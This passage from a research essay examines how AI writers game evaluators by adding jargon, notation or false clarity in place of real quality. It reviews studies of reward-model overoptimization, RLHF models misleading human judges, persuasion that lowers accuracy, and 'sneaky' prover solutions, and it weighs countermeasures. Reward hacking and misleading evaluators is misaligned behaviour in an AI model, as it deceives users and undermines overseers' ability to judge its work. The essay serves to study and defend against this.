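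The model also assumes that each extra unit of ornament raises the judge's rating by the same amount. Eriksson added only one equation to an abstract, so his experiment can't show whether three more would have raised the rating further or made readers suspicious.

In the last row of the table, unlike the others, ornament and quality compete for effort. With an effort of 0.5, the writer could produce one unit of quality and no ornament, but gets a higher score by producing 0.75 units of quality and putting the remaining effort into ornament. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a related result by adapting a 1991 model of employees whose bosses can measure only part of their work. When effort is limited and the evaluation leaves out some aspects of quality, an AI system optimized for the evaluation puts too little effort into those aspects.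 Similarly, a writer has little reason to find out whether an obscure premise is true if the judge can't tell.

Repeated selection can turn the editor's situation into the writer's. Suppose a developer trains a model on the winning draft, generates 100 new drafts and repeats the process. Quality and ornament both rise, with quality rising five times as fast. But the model may eventually reach the limit of its ability, so that its drafts no longer differ in quality. If they still differ in ornament as much as before, each round adds about 0.49 units of ornament and no quality. About eight such rounds would add the four units that the writer chose.

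### Evidence from selection and training

In experiments, selection often helps at first, as the model predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a large reward model's scores as true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate them. They then optimized a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores, either by picking the highest-scoring of many answers or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score rose and then fell.

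The fall doesn't fit the model of 100 drafts. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, a higher score always predicts higher quality. So some of the smaller models' errors must have been of another kind, such as scoring rare answers far too high.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports similar experiments with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gains closely matched those expected from choosing among random draws from a bell curve with noisy feedback. The formula for those expected gains implies that they grow very slowly with the amount of preference data. But the methods only pick or reweight answers that a fixed model already gives, so the results are little evidence about a writer who learns new habits.

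Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, provide a real-world parallel to both situations. They had language models argue with people in the UK about political issues and measured how far people's opinions moved. In one test, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. For the open models they tested, this moved opinion by an extra 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

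They also compared two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but that OpenAI had trained differently. The newer one moved opinion by 3.5 points more, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Accuracy therefore fell much more for each point of persuasion gained than it did when a reward model chose among replies. But OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, and the lower accuracy may have had nothing to do with optimizing for approval.

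Two other findings fit this account. Picking the best reply helped less with the most advanced AI models, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. Models were also most persuasive when they made many factual claims, which tended to make them less accurate. Telling a model to make things up lowered its accuracy further but didn't make it more persuasive. The false claims seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims, much as hidden errors are a side effect of ornament.

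In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar trade-off with simulated audiences. Optimizing a model's sales pitches raised sales by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent, even though the model had instructions to stay truthful.

### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, people approved of the answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and of the programs 14 points more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. People accepted 48 percent of the wrong programs, up from 30 percent before RLHF.

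The programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check separately) and more tangled logic. Since the evaluators couldn't easily follow the code, they relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this apparently direct evidence that training for approval produces obscurity. The software cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all.

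In terms of the writer model, this made quality almost impossible to produce. A language model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by sounding right, and a judge without the full story can't detect the error. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models used with the stories, but restored the missing text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

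The evidence about unreadable programs has a similar weakness. The software cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited each solution to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming training or the tests with people, so they haven't shown that the effect on programs would disappear. They also accept that optimizing for approval can create an incentive to mislead, but their result suggests that this incentive matters less when a model can also raise its score by being right. This is only partly reassuring for philosophy, because nobody can give the judge the equivalent of the missing story.

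Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied tasks closer to philosophy in that respect. They trained small LLM judges to imitate a much larger one, then trained other models to score well with the small judges. When the small judges didn't reason before scoring, the trained models got higher and higher scores from them but lower ones from the large judge. When the small judges reasoned first, the large judge's scores rose too, because the trained models had learned to write answers that misled it. The same strategy also misled GPT-4.1 when it was the judge in a popular benchmark.

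The two kinds of small judge had agreed with the large one about equally well on a fixed set of answers. A fixed test, such as one with five versions of each critique, can therefore miss weaknesses that appear only when a model trains against the judge. It is more informative if it covers the flaws that the model is likely to find. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a model first exploits the flaw with the highest product of two rates, how often the model already produces it and how often the judge accepts it.

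### Training models to write checkable arguments

One countermeasure is to reward text for being easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why rewarding only correct answers isn't enough. A model they trained only to get school math problems right became more accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes in judging them.

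They then trained a large model in two roles, with a much smaller model as the checker. The large model was rewarded for solutions the checker accepted, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new checker on examples that included the latest misleading solutions. The helpful solutions became more accurate, and people got better at judging them.

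The helpful model solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with about 80 percent for the model trained only on correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions also became subtler over time, and people seemed to get worse at spotting their errors, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. The solver got 57.0 percent of the problems right, and accuracy after translation was 56.9 percent. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

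Both methods require known right answers during training. For philosophy, a developer would have to use expert ratings instead, and training on them would reproduce any bias they contain. Kim and Lee also count a translation as faithful if it reaches the same final answer, which is too weak a test for a philosophical argument. A translator could replace a bad argument for free will with a better one for the same conclusion, and the translation would still count as faithful.

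### Judging a plain paraphrase

Another option is to have one model rewrite the argument in plain language and show the judge only the paraphrase. If the paraphrase removes all the ornament, the effective value of *b* is zero, and the writer gains nothing by adding more.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of judges that favor their own answers. A separate model rewrote both answers in the same style before the judge compared them. With an "attractive" style, one small model's measured self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percent. The study didn't test plain paraphrases or irrelevant notation.

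Paraphrasing works well for the line about *B* and *n* in the Dahlia argument, which a good paraphrase would drop or reduce to an obviously useless remark. It works less well for obscure prose, because the paraphraser has to guess the meaning. Suppose a critique says only that "Dahlia's believing is the place where the ought arrives". One paraphraser might take this to mean that the premise that her beliefs are all true contains a hidden moral claim, which is the correct objection. Another might take it to mean that the premise reporting her belief already contains an "ought", which is the mistake that experts rated close to 0. The score would depend on the paraphraser's guess, and a helpful paraphraser will tend to guess the better objection. A writer trained on such scores could learn to write suggestive sentences and rely on the paraphraser to work out the objection.

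Asking for several independent paraphrases and using the lowest score would remove that reward. But a clear argument that is difficult could then get a low score because of one careless paraphrase.

Rewriting an argument in plain language can also remove notation it needs. In the argument about God's knowledge, the symbols separate two readings of "must". A paraphrase such as "if God knows you will go, you must go" confuses them again. When the notation might matter, the judge should also see the original, although any unnecessary notation or jargon in it could then sway the judge.

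*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes a method that leaves the text unchanged. A separate model identifies stylistic features of a research idea, such as wordiness, and generates an instruction for the judge not to reward them. This avoids paraphrasing errors, but it relies on the judge to follow the instruction. Some judges have failed to follow simpler ones, such as to ignore length.

### Penalizing obscurity

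A developer could also subtract points for ornament. With a penalty of *p* points per unit, the writer in the model chooses

> *f* = (*b* − *p*)/*c*_f

A penalty of 0.2 cancels the bias exactly, and the true value of the text rises from −0.2 to 1. But because ornament takes so little effort to add, small errors in the penalty matter. If *p* is 0.15, the writer still adds one unit of ornament. If *p* is 0.3, *f* is −2, so the writer removes useful notation or technical terms. Training on counterexamples in which the losing answer always contains the jargon could overcorrect in the same way.

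Shapira and colleagues propose a more cautious penalty for flattery, just large enough to stop training from making flattery more common than it was in the original model. A similar penalty for ornament could limit the damage from training, but would leave in place whatever ornament the model already used.

Any penalty for obscurity also needs a way to detect it. A readability formula isn't enough, because it misses obscure prose written in short words. An LLM judge might do better, but it could be misled by prose that only seems clear, much as Nguyen warns that people mistake a feeling of clarity for understanding.

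False clarity, meaning text that only seems clear, is then another kind of ornament. Suppose the judge rewards it as much as jargon, it takes as little effort to write, and the writer has a total effort budget of 0.5. The writer would use 2.48 units of each. A penalty that eliminated the jargon would raise false clarity to 2.98 units, because the writer would put some of the freed effort into it. Quality would still rise from 0.62 to 0.75 and total ornament would fall, but the remaining ornament would be false clarity, which the penalty can't detect.

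A developer could instead plant a flaw in a sound argument, for example by deleting the box from □*K*, and reward styles of writing in which readers find the flaw more often. This would work even for unsettled questions, such as whether people have free will, because the developer knows where the flaw is. The method covers only the kinds of error that someone thinks to plant, but it wouldn't reward jargon or false clarity that made those errors harder to find.
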